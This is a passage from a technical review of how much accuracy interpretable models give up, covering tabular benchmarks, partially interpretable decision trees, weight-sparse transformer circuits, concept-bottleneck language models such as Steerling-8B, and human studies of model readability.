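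The leaderboard doesn't measure readability, and an EBM that someone could read may score below 1,254. By default, an EBM has several times as many pair terms as inputs. Ensembling can also make the model non-additive. Averaging several additive scores keeps the result additive, but averaging the predicted probabilities doesn't, because each score first passes through an S-shaped curve.

### Foundation models for tables

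Kumo-Tabular is a *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network pretrained on many other datasets, often synthetic. A user gives it the labelled rows of a new dataset together with the rows to predict, and it predicts them without further training. The ten highest entries on the leaderboard are all tabular foundation models. A tuned EBM should beat the best of them less than 2% of the time.

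Tabular foundation models challenge the statistical case for restriction, which is strongest when data are scarce. *TabArena* reports that they excel on smaller datasets, where a restricted class should have the advantage. A plausible explanation is that pretraining builds in expectations about which patterns are likely in a table. Like a restriction, these expectations reduce the error from choosing a model with little data, but they leave the model unreadable. Cheng, Gao and colleagues found that improving only the synthetic training data raised their model's rating on numerical tasks by 228 points.

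The best unrestricted model also changes over time. In one table of the 2025 paper, tuned and ensembled LightGBM was 37 points behind the leader, a neural network. By October 2026 it was 547 points behind. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the set of competing models has changed. Still, a 2022 study that found an additive model as accurate as boosted trees did not compare it with today's best model.

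Cheng, Gao and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets. In some of them, the test rows come from later dates than the training rows, or from different groups. The suite's 41 entries include linear models but no EBM, so the results don't measure how well an EBM performs under such changes. Tuned and ensembled linear models score about the same as tuned random forests on the 98 classification datasets (949 points against 940), but far lower on the 44 numerical datasets (793 against 917). The accuracy lost by using a readable form thus depends on the kind of task as well as on the model.

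### What 143 published comparisons can show

Doohan and colleagues found that neither additive models nor neural networks consistently performed better, but most of the networks in their review were small. Only 35% of the 430 datasets came with enough detail to calculate the network's size. Among those, the median network had 21 parameters excluding the input layer, roughly equivalent to one hidden layer of ten units. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven inputs. With so few rows, a flexible model can easily lose more accuracy to estimation error than it gains by modeling interactions, so these conditions suit an additive model.

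The finding also leaves room for large differences. Doohan and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the ratio between the two errors,

$$\log\frac{\text{RMSE of the additive model}}{\text{RMSE of the network}},$$

which is positive when the network is better. They adjusted for the year, the field, the size of the dataset and the size of the network. For their reference case, a small dataset and a small network in 2011, the estimate is 0.11 with a standard error of 0.28. The 95% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.66. The additive model's error could therefore be 36% lower than the network's or 93% higher, and the difference would still count as "not significant".

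Results from the same paper tend to be very similar. In the comparisons that use the AUC, 97% of the variation that remains after the adjustments is between papers. These 111 comparisons come from 37 papers and contain about as much information as 38 independent ones. The similarity may come partly from the data, since a paper on fisheries tends to use several fisheries datasets. It may also come from researchers' habits in preparing data and tuning models, which most papers don't describe in enough detail to check.

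In papers from before 2017, additive models had the better AUC on small datasets, and until about 2015 networks had a slight advantage on large ones. Neither difference is significant in recent years. Better training methods could explain the change, but Doohan and colleagues can't test this without knowing what those methods were.

Publication habits can bias the results toward either kind of model. Authors who propose a new network have little reason to spend weeks improving the additive model they compare it with, and vice versa. When a paper reported several versions of a model, the reviewers recorded the best one, which favours the kind with more versions. The authors' own verdicts favour networks on 27% of the datasets and additive models on 19%, with ties on 9%. On the rest they gave no clear verdict, often because the paper was mainly about another model.

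### Datasets on which everyone does well

The choice of datasets can determine the outcome of an accuracy comparison. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) include a dataset of 3,772 patients, 6.1% of whom have thyroid disease. Their decision trees are 93.9% accurate and a random forest is 92.6% accurate, but predicting that every patient is healthy would also be 93.9% accurate, so the trees' higher score doesn't show that they detect the disease better. On a dataset of software modules, 6.9% of which are defective, the trees and the forest all reach 93.1%, which is again the score for always answering no. The researchers warn that a constant answer already scores well on such data.

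Preparing the data can have a similar effect. To make an exact search for trees possible, Schwartz and colleagues recorded only whether each measurement exceeds its median. A dataset of banknotes has four measurements, which leaves only 16 possible inputs. A tree of depth four can represent every function of four yes–no inputs, so a forest can't represent anything more. The comparison therefore can't show any advantage a forest would have had on the original measurements.

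Selecting datasets strictly reduces some of these problems. Papernotes' *TabArena*, a summary of the benchmark paper, reports that the maintainers kept 51 of 1,053 candidate datasets after applying ten criteria, such as uniqueness and a realistic source. But an average over any collection depends on its mix of noisy and nearly noise-free tasks, and someone whose data are unlike the collection can learn little from that average.

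### The knot data and the danger of a weak baseline

Results on one scientific dataset have given three different impressions of how much accuracy a readable model gives up. The dataset contains 243,746 mathematical knots, and Phan and colleagues used it to test their projected models, predicting each knot's signature from 17 measurements. In 2021, Davies and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a network that was right about 78% of the time. In 2024, the paper that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) reported 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters, compared with the original network's 300,000. The much smaller, more readable model also seemed to be more accurate.

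Next to the models that Phan and colleagues trained, both of these scores look low:

| Model | Approximate number of parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original network (three hidden layers of 300 units) | 300,000 | 78.0% |
| KAN with one hidden node | 200 | 81.6% |
| New network (hidden layers of 64 and 32 units) | 12,000 | 95.8% |
| Neural additive model | 210,000 | 92.4% |
| Projected model, 8 projections | 98,000 | 93.6% |
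| Projected model, 17 projections | 210,000 | 95.0% |
| Projected model, 64 projections | 790,000 | 95.9% |

The new network is about 25 times smaller than the original, so the original did not lack capacity. Phan and colleagues found in the original's published code that training stopped as soon as a single check showed no improvement. They think this was probably too early, and they trained their own models for 50 passes through the data without early stopping.

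The KAN leads the weaker network by 3.6 points but trails the better-trained one by 14.2. The plain additive model also beats the KAN, by nearly 11 points. This KAN had a single hidden node, so all 14 of its output scores depended on one number, and its result doesn't show that KANs in general are poor at the task. The strength of a claim to match "a neural network" depends on how well that network was trained, and nobody could have told from the 78% alone that 96% was possible.

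How much accuracy the additive form loses also depends on how researchers pose the question. The results above treat the signature as a choice among 14 classes, and there the additive model is 3.4 points behind the network. Phan and colleagues also trained models to predict the signature as a single number. The network's accuracy barely changed, at 94.7%, but the additive model's fell to 65.0%, almost 30 points below the network's. The classifier has a separate set of 17 curves for every class, 238 in total, and picks the class with the highest sum. The single-number model has only 17 curves, which makes it much easier to read.

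A known formula suggests why 17 curves are too few. Davies and colleagues estimated the signature as

$$\frac{\lambda a}{2(a^2+b^2)},$$

where $\lambda$ is one of the 17 measurements, the longitudinal translation, and $a$ and $b$ are the real and imaginary parts of another quantity, the meridional translation. The effect of each measurement depends on the others, so no sum of separate curves can reproduce the formula. On the test set of Phan and colleagues, this short expression is 74.5% accurate, almost as accurate as the original network with all 17 measurements.

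The projected model with eight projections scored 91.5% on the single-number task with no complexity penalty. It scored 85.5% with the moderate penalties that the researchers preferred, and 69.9% with penalties ten times as strong. They turned one of the moderately penalised models into formulas that use three measurements and reach about 81%. One of these formulas has 52 constants and scores about 7 points higher than the hand-made formula, but few people would find it as informative.

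Published formulas also need testing. Phan and colleagues recalculated the accuracy of several formulas extracted from KANs in the 2024 paper. One, reported at 82.8%, reached 79.3% after they added a factor of one half. Two others, reported at 62.6% and 77.8%, both scored 27.0%. Since the formulas differ, the identical scores suggest that, as printed, they give nearly every knot the same answer. Misprints or differences in how the measurements are scaled could be the cause. The researchers could not evaluate another formula because it lacked parentheses.

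### Equal accuracy in predicting re-arrest

CORELS, an algorithm by Angelino and colleagues, learned a short rule list for Broward County that is the most cited case of a readable model matching a complex one. The list is as accurate as the COMPAS risk score. To judge what that means, we need to know how accurate any model can be on this task.

Schwartz and colleagues use a version of the COMPAS data with 6,172 people and 13 inputs. Of these people, 45.5% re-offended, so predicting "no" for everyone is right 54.5% of the time. A neural network, chosen by a search over several kinds of model, was right 68.8% of the time. This is a gain of about 14 percentage points, so a model two points less accurate than the network would lose about a seventh of the gain.

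A loss of that size would also be hard to detect. If a fifth of the people serve as test cases, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 69% is 1.3 points, so two models can easily look equal on one such test even if one is two points better.

Equal accuracy may mean that re-arrest is too noisy for a more complex model to predict it any better, as Rudin argues. A court that has only these inputs therefore has good reason to use the short list. The result is weak evidence about richer data, such as images or detailed medical records, where more of the outcome may be predictable.

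Even this limited conclusion calls for some caution, because two scores near 80% on the knot data also looked like a common ceiling. The evidence for a ceiling is better for re-arrest, because it comes from several learning methods and does not depend on one poorly trained network.

Two equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. If each is wrong about 31.2% of people, they could disagree about as many as 62.4%. They could also make different kinds of mistakes. Among 1,000 people, one model might wrongly flag 200 and miss 112 who re-offend, while the other wrongly flags 112 and misses 200. A court would be unlikely to treat these models as interchangeable, although their accuracy is the same.

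### Letting a black box answer the difficult cases

In a *partially interpretable* model, a readable model handles some inputs and passes the rest to a black box. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs that the readable model handles. Since the readable model may pass every input to the black box, the class of such hybrids includes the black box itself, so it is universal whenever the black box comes from a universal class.

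Schwartz and colleagues build hybrids from decision trees. Each leaf either gives its own answer or sends its cases to the black box. A cost $\lambda$ for each deferred case decides which. For a leaf with $n$ training cases, the tree defers if

$$\frac{\text{errors of the black box}}{n}+\lambda<\frac{\text{errors of the leaf's most common answer}}{n}.$$

Suppose 100 people reach a leaf, and 70 of them were arrested again. Predicting "arrest" for everyone at the leaf is wrong for 30 of them, and the black box is wrong for 20. With $\lambda=0.05$, the penalized error of deferring to the black box is $0.20+0.05=0.25$, which is less than the 0.30 error of predicting "arrest", so the tree defers. With $\lambda=0.15$, the penalized error rises to 0.35, so the tree predicts "arrest" instead. $\lambda$ is the largest increase in error rate that the designer will accept for a readable prediction.

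Varying $\lambda$ produces a curve of accuracy against coverage. For a dataset of 4,601 emails, in which the task is to recognise spam, some of the points are:

| Emails the tree answers | Accuracy of the hybrid | Accuracy lost on those emails |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 94.7% | – |
| 30.5% | 93.6% | 3.6 points |
| 53.7% | 90.9% | 7.1 points |
| 79.8% | 83.0% | 14.7 points |

The last column divides the hybrid's total loss by its coverage, because only the emails that the tree classifies can contribute to the loss. This loss per classified email rises as the tree takes on harder cases. On the voting records of members of the US Congress, by contrast, a tree that predicts the party of 85.5% of the members is as accurate as the black box, at 96.2%.

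The spam figures overstate how much accuracy readable models lose. The black box used the exact measurements of each email, while the trees used only whether each measurement was above its median. In another experiment, Schwartz and colleagues tuned the trees and gave them the exact measurements. The average accuracy over all levels of deferral was then between 94.3% and 94.9%, compared with about 87.5% before. The tuned trees may have been larger, and the two averages come from different test sets, but a difference of seven points is still large.

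### How much a smarter tree would help

The simplest way to build a hybrid is to grow an ordinary tree with CART, without using the black box, and then apply the deferral rule to its leaves. Schwartz and colleagues compared this method with a version of CART that accounts for deferral at every split, and with an exhaustive search. On 15 datasets, the average scores of all the methods were within 0.6 points of one another.

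They also prove a limit on how much a better method could gain. Assume for simplicity that the black box is equally accurate everywhere and that CART has found the best tree without deferral, which has error $R$. Let $c$ be the error of the black box plus $\lambda$, which is the cost of deferring a case.

1. The simple method can answer every case at a cost of $R$ or defer every case at a cost of $c$, so its cost is at most the smaller of the two.
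2. A leaf's most common answer is wrong for at most half of its cases. Deferral can therefore reduce the cost of a leaf to a fraction $2c$ of its errors at best, so no tree in the class can have a total cost below $2cR$ (or below $R$, if $c$ exceeds one half).
3. The difference between the two costs is largest when $c=R$, where it is $R(1-2R)$.

This expression has a maximum of 1/8, or 12.5 points, at $R=1/4$, and is 0.08 at $R=0.1$. The guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result, since 12.5 points is more than the whole fall in accuracy in the spam table. It does show that a smarter method could matter when the black box is much better in some regions than in others.

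The researchers constructed such a case using artificial data in which one yes–no input shows whether the black box is always right or only guessing, but reveals nothing about the correct answer. Ordinary CART gains no accuracy by splitting on this input. The methods that account for deferral do split on it, and they were clearly more accurate at the same coverage.

Exhaustive search also has an advantage on problems that resemble parity, where no single input is informative. On one of these, its accuracy averaged 72.5%, compared with 51.6% for the simple method. Schwartz and colleagues left three such problems out of their averages because they favour exhaustive search by design. The search ran out of memory on the two largest datasets.

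### Trees, rules and bird species

Earlier hybrids used other readable forms. According to Schwartz and colleagues, Wang and Lin built them from linear models and rules in 2021, and Frost and colleagues used decision lists in 2024. In a decision list, the black box receives every case that no rule covers. Frost's team compared lists with trees using the largest model of each type whose error stayed within half a percentage point of the black box's, and the lists performed better in that comparison.

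Two models chosen in this way can differ in both coverage and accuracy, so a single point may not show which is better. Schwartz and colleagues compared the methods at equal coverage along the whole curve. On the four datasets with more than 10,000 rows, no difference exceeded 0.4 points. The trees were ahead by 0.6 to 1.0 points on average over 13 datasets, but this lead came from small datasets with large random variation. On the re-arrest data, the hybrids averaged 66.9% accuracy with lists and 67.7% to 67.9% with trees.

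When a hybrid answers from its tree instead of deferring, the path through the tree determines the prediction, so everyone who follows the same path gets the same answer. This is an advantage over approximate explanations of a black box. For deferred cases, the only explanation available is the reason for deferring them. These cases also tend to be the ones that are hard for the tree to predict, and in court they may involve the people for whom a reason matters most.

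Schwartz and colleagues also applied the method to photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network first predicts 112 named features, such as the colour of the bill. These features form a *concept bottleneck*, a layer of human-understandable variables through which a prediction must pass. Usually a second network, here with about 60,000 parameters, then predicts the species from the features. The researchers replaced this second network with a tree of depth eight that can defer to a network working directly from the pixels. The hybrid was as accurate as the usual design when the tree classified 57% of the photographs.

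The tree assigned a species to a photograph of a green kingfisher by checking features in turn. A belted kingfisher followed the same path through four questions, but its grey back led to a leaf that defers to the black box, which identified the bird correctly. A network predicts the features that the tree checks, so a path can describe the bird wrongly even when the species is right.

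## Language models trained to be readable

Table inputs such as age or blood pressure already mean something to a reader, whereas a language model's inputs are fragments of text. Rudin agrees that enormous networks dominate for text, but two companies have trained language models under restrictions that should make them easier to read. OpenAI set almost all of a network's connections to zero, while Guide Labs left the connections unrestricted and trained its network to express its predictions partly through named concepts. OpenAI's researchers report that their restriction multiplies the computation required by 100 to 1,000, while Guide Labs reports only a small penalty.

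### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called its hidden state. Each position in the list is a channel. Each layer in turn reads from the hidden states and adds to them. Some layers consist of neurons much like the hidden units in the classical theorem and process each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens. An attention head computes a key and a value for every earlier token and a query for the current one. It compares the query with the keys, gives more weight to tokens whose keys match, and adds the weighted average of their values to the current token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for every possible output token.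 In an ordinary transformer, called dense, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel.

### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers to predict the next token of Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each training step has two parts:

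1. An ordinary optimiser adjusts every weight, including those that are currently zero, to reduce the prediction error.
2. The procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero.

A connection cut during training can return if its new value is large enough. The network starts out dense, and the number of remaining weights usually falls over the first half of training.

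In principle, this restriction excludes no function if the network can grow. A dense network fits inside a sparse one with layers a thousand times as wide, because the dense network's weights fill at most a thousandth of each matrix in the sparse one. The restriction matters when the network's size and amount of training are fixed.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to choose between `.add` and `+=` based on whether a variable holds a set or a string. In a third, the correct choice depends on whether a list is nested inside another list.

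For each task, a pruning algorithm then searches for the smallest part of the network that can do it. The algorithm attaches a switch to every node, which is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the hidden state. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data. The algorithm adjusts the switches to minimise a combination of the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining nodes form a *circuit*. Its size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, that connect these nodes, and is reported as the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

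Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also checked that each circuit was responsible for performance on its task. The network could still do the task when they froze every node outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the nodes inside.

In a network of fixed total size, cutting more weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. The same number of connections can be arranged in more ways in a wider network, and their positions carry information too. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11 bits per connection, in addition to the bits for the weight's value.

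### A circuit that closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the token that opens the string, which is either `("` or `('`. One neuron's output is positive for both tokens, so it detects a quotation mark. The other's is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
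2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key. Its query is always about the same positive number, so the last token gives most of its attention to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the type as its value and copies it to the last token. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

The same four components (the two neurons, the key–query channel and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which are not used in this task. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning in all kinds of code.

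The circuit for nested lists gives better evidence of understanding because it led to a testable prediction. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold, which determines whether the model closes one list or two. The average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one. When the researchers tried longer lists, the full, unpruned network closed too few brackets, as predicted. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error.

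This circuit is also more complicated than a short description suggests. Its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the description leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because current chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and sparse models, whose nonzero weights are scattered, can't use these units efficiently. On Nvidia's H100, the units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The researchers argue that even specially designed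 hardware could not close the gap between sparse and dense models, because it would have to route every weight individually. They therefore don't expect sparse models of this kind to match the most capable models.

They have also not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Complex behaviour in a more capable model might need an enormous circuit, or it might have no simple description, a possibility the theorems on explanation length allow.

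The edge count is only a proxy for readability, and freezing a node at its average is a lenient test. A stricter test sets the nodes outside a circuit to values they took on other text, and in early experiments the circuits did much worse on it.

Since most existing models are dense, the team also tried to use a sparse model to read a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match an already trained dense model, along with "bridges", simple maps that translate hidden states between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

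### Concept bottlenecks and the information they lose

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck. A bird classifier with this design predicts named features, called concepts, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Training requires correct labels for both the concepts and the outputs, and penalises errors in both. If the step from concepts to output is linear, the output is a weighted sum of concepts, and a person can check each term.

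Two inputs with the same concept values must receive the same prediction. This does little harm if the concepts determine the answer, as a bird's markings often determine its species. In language, concepts rarely determine the next word. For example, two sentences might both be labeled "football" and "formal tone" and still continue differently.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, describe the loss with the inequality

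$$I(Y;\hat Y)\le I(Y;C)\le I(Y;Z).$$

Here $I(Y;Z)$ is the information the input $Z$ carries about the correct output $Y$, $C$ is the set of concepts, and $\hat Y$ is the best prediction the readable form allows. If $I(Y;C)$ is lower than $I(Y;Z)$, the model needs more or better concepts. If $I(Y;\hat Y)$ is lower than $I(Y;C)$, the form is too simple, for example when it is linear but the output depends on the product of two concepts.

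A *residual* restores the missing information by giving the model a second route from the input to the output:

$$f(z)=F(c(z))+r(z).$$

If $r$ comes from a universal class, so does the whole model, because $r$ can approximate the difference between the target and $F$. If the target is the product of two inputs, for example, $F$ could be the best additive fit and $r$ the remaining interaction.

So far, $r$ could still supply the entire product and leave $F$ at zero. To prevent this, Barbiero and colleagues propose two conditions. *Isolation* means that the residual can't influence how $F$ learns. To achieve it, training fits $F$ to the data as if no residual existed, and $r$ learns only to correct $F$'s predictions. *Consistency* means that changing a concept has the same effect with and without the residual. If removing the concept "round" lowers the score for "apple" by 0.5 in $F$, it must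 also lower the full model's score by 0.5.

They tested these ideas on small language models trained on children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as roughly the number of equally likely tokens. A model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Adding a residual removed most of the difference, and the model with an isolated residual had the perplexity closest to the ordinary model's.

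When Barbiero and colleagues switched off the isolated residual, perplexity returned to about the level of the concept-only model. Most of the recovered accuracy therefore came from the residual, which nobody can read. The experiment supports the claim that one model can contain a readable predictor and an accurate but unreadable correction to it. This is narrower than their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "is an artefact of model design". A model that relies on its residual for accuracy also doesn't meet one of their own requirements for interpretability, that the output depends only on the concepts.

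Isolation and consistency did protect the concepts' influence. With an unconstrained residual, changing a concept affected the next token only about a third as much as in the concept-only model. The effect was about twice as large with the isolated residual, and it stayed the same when the residual was turned off.

### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt of this kind is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Ismail, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it. It is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right. Between the last layer and the output scores, a concept module splits the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

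$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon.$$

Each $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a named concept is present, and $K_i$ is a list of numbers the model has learned for that concept. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ do the same for about 100,000 further unnamed concepts, called "unknown" concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the output scores are linear in $h$, each score splits into the same three parts. A score of 4.0 might consist of 2.1 from named concepts, 1.4 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual.

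The split is exact because the residual $\varepsilon$ is defined as the hidden state minus the other two parts. We could subtract any vectors from any transformer's hidden state and get an equally exact split by defining the residual the same way. With the residual included, the three parts add up to the original hidden state, so the module by itself doesn't exclude any function the transformer could compute.

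The parts get their meaning from training. One penalty applies when the named concepts don't match the labels on the text. Each label covers a whole passage, so the model combines a concept's values for each token into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If the values for three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this probability is $1-0.5\times0.8\times0.9=0.64$. Other penalties train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and discourage overlap between the two groups. Training also switches off parts of the residual at random to keep the model from relying on it too much.

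Another danger is *leakage*, where a concept carries information beyond what its name describes. A variable called "sports" might also encode a person's gender. To limit this, early training often replaces the model's concept values with the correct labels.

### Whether the concepts mean what their names say

No existing list of concepts covered a whole training corpus, so Guide Labs made one automatically. A language model attached about 500 million tags to 44 million passages. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,700 concepts. A smaller network then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training data.

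Ismail and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, participants saw the words most typical of passages labelled with that concept, but not its name, and tried to name what the words had in common. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses and were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, participants then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts.

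The study shows that most of the labels are sensible names for groups of passages. It doesn't show that the model's internal variables match the labels, because the word lists came from the labelled text, not the model. To test that match, Guide Labs asked a language model to rate each concept in a sample against the tokens whose scores that concept raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

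The error in predicting the labels, another measure of the match, is only 0.002, but this is weak evidence because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0022.

Inserting a concept into the hidden state is a more direct test, since the model should then write about that concept. Building the concepts into the architecture was not enough to give them reliable control over the output. In a late checkpoint from the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers inserted them. They traced this failure to training, which had never included such insertions, and added a short phase that did. The average score for expressing the concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

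Named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the output scores. This figure doesn't show how much the named ones contribute, and there are three times as many unnamed ones.

In an independent test of Steerling-8B, Barbiero and colleagues measured whether changes that affect the model's final hidden state also affect its named concepts, on a scale from 0 (all do) to 1 (none do). The score was below 0.1 with the 500 or so most active concepts, whereas a comparable test of the written reasoning of another model, Qwen2.5, gave a score above 0.8. Five hundred concepts are too many to inspect for a single prediction, and keeping only 16 made the predictions worse. The calculation left out the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much named and unnamed concepts each contribute to the predictions.

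### Testing the claim of a fixed cost

To find out how much the concept module costs, Guide Labs trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the module. One kind was autoregressive, which means that it predicts one token after another, and the other was a diffusion model like Steerling-8B. They trained several sizes of each at four computing budgets, over a roughly thousandfold range. For every budget they estimated the lowest achievable loss, and then fitted a curve $L=aC^{\alpha}$ to the four results, where $C$ is the amount of computing. A separate fit to all the runs estimated the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited size and data. The brackets give 90% intervals:

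| Model | Exponent $\alpha$ | Estimated floor of the loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Ismail and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a "small, fixed" amount and that its performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. But with a fixed difference between exponents, the difference in loss still changes with scale. Over a thousandfold increase in computing, the fitted loss of the diffusion model with concepts falls by 12% relative to that of the plain one. If we extended the curves far enough, the models with concepts would always end up with lower loss than the plain ones.

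That is probably an effect of the experiment's design, because every model carried the same library of concepts, whatever its size. The concept module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the loss of the smallest models with concepts and makes their curves look steeper. The sweep therefore can't separate the loss added by making a model readable from the loss added by giving it a library that is too large for it.

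The estimated floors suggest the same problem. With unlimited model size and data, the best possible loss depends on how predictable the text is, which a concept module can't change. Yet both estimates are about 0.7 lower with the module. The interval for the diffusion model with concepts runs from 0.14 to 2.47, which is too wide to establish what happens at large scale.

The fits predicted the loss of Steerling-8B fairly well, giving 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72. This supports the curve for models with concepts, but measuring how much the module raises the loss at that size would require training a second eight-billion-parameter model on the same data without the module.

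Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with models from other developers, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The average scores, in percent, are:

| Model | Before instruction tuning (7 tests) | After instruction tuning (6 tests) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
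| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the other models' average, in line with the company's statement that it comes within about 10%. Compared with individual models, it ranges from 3 points ahead of LLaMA2 to 16 points behind OLMo 2. After instruction tuning, it scores 26% below the average.

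None of these gaps measures how much performance a model loses by being readable. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute than its competitors, which lowers its scores for a reason unrelated to concepts. Its main training data contained little mathematics and code, and its training schedule at first hid too many tokens, which damaged its general knowledge until a later phase of training repaired it. The company that built the model also designed the comparison and most of the measures of interpretability. Three of the four measures it tracked as models grew are close to quantities that training directly optimises, so their improvement with scale is weaker evidence than it might seem.

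### Why the reported costs differ

Gao and colleagues compare the computing needed for equal ability, while Ismail and colleagues compare the loss at equal computing. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computing. On the fitted curve for plain autoregressive models, lowering the loss by 5% takes more than twice as much computing. Even so, a small change in loss is hard to reconcile with a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in computing unless the restrictions are very different.

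Sparse weights restrict every step between the text and the output. In the string-closing circuit, a reader can follow a quotation mark through each neuron and channel that affects the answer. However, Barbiero and colleagues write that weight sparsity constrains how a model computes "but not what the model's components mean." Training does not label these parts, so researchers had to work out their meanings by hand.

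Many of Steerling-8B's components are named, but the transformer beneath them is unrestricted. The model can show that the concept "contract law" raised a word's score, but not how the network identified the passage as being about contract law. Its residual also lets information bypass the concepts, much as a partially interpretable tree can pass difficult cases to a black box. Guide Labs tried removing the residual in a smaller model, which forced every prediction through the named and unnamed concepts. This reduced the model's ability enough that the company kept the residual.

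## What people can do with readable models

Counting a model's leaves, curves or connections only lets us guess how easily someone can read it. Several research groups have tested people directly by asking them to work out predictions, spot errors or judge whether a model is fit for use.

### Working out a prediction by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave each of 1,000 online participants a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning. Participants worked out the yes–no prediction for one case, using a worksheet for the arithmetic in the regression and the network. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new prediction, without providing a worksheet for redoing the arithmetic.

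The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had really tried. Guessing would be right half the time on each question and a quarter of the time on both:

| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The order is what most researchers would expect, but the scores are low. If everyone who couldn't do the task guessed, about 27% of participants worked out the regression's prediction for the original case, compared with 54% for the tree. The worksheet may be partly responsible, because its instructions included putting the total through the S-shaped curve and comparing the result with 0.5, although the sign of the total already gives the answer.

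Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations a computer performs could serve as a common measure of readability. By their count, a path of five questions through a tree takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. People took longer as the number of operations increased for every kind of model, and some spent over half an hour on a network, but accuracy fell clearly only for trees. Every network needed more operations than any regression, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its form.

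### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

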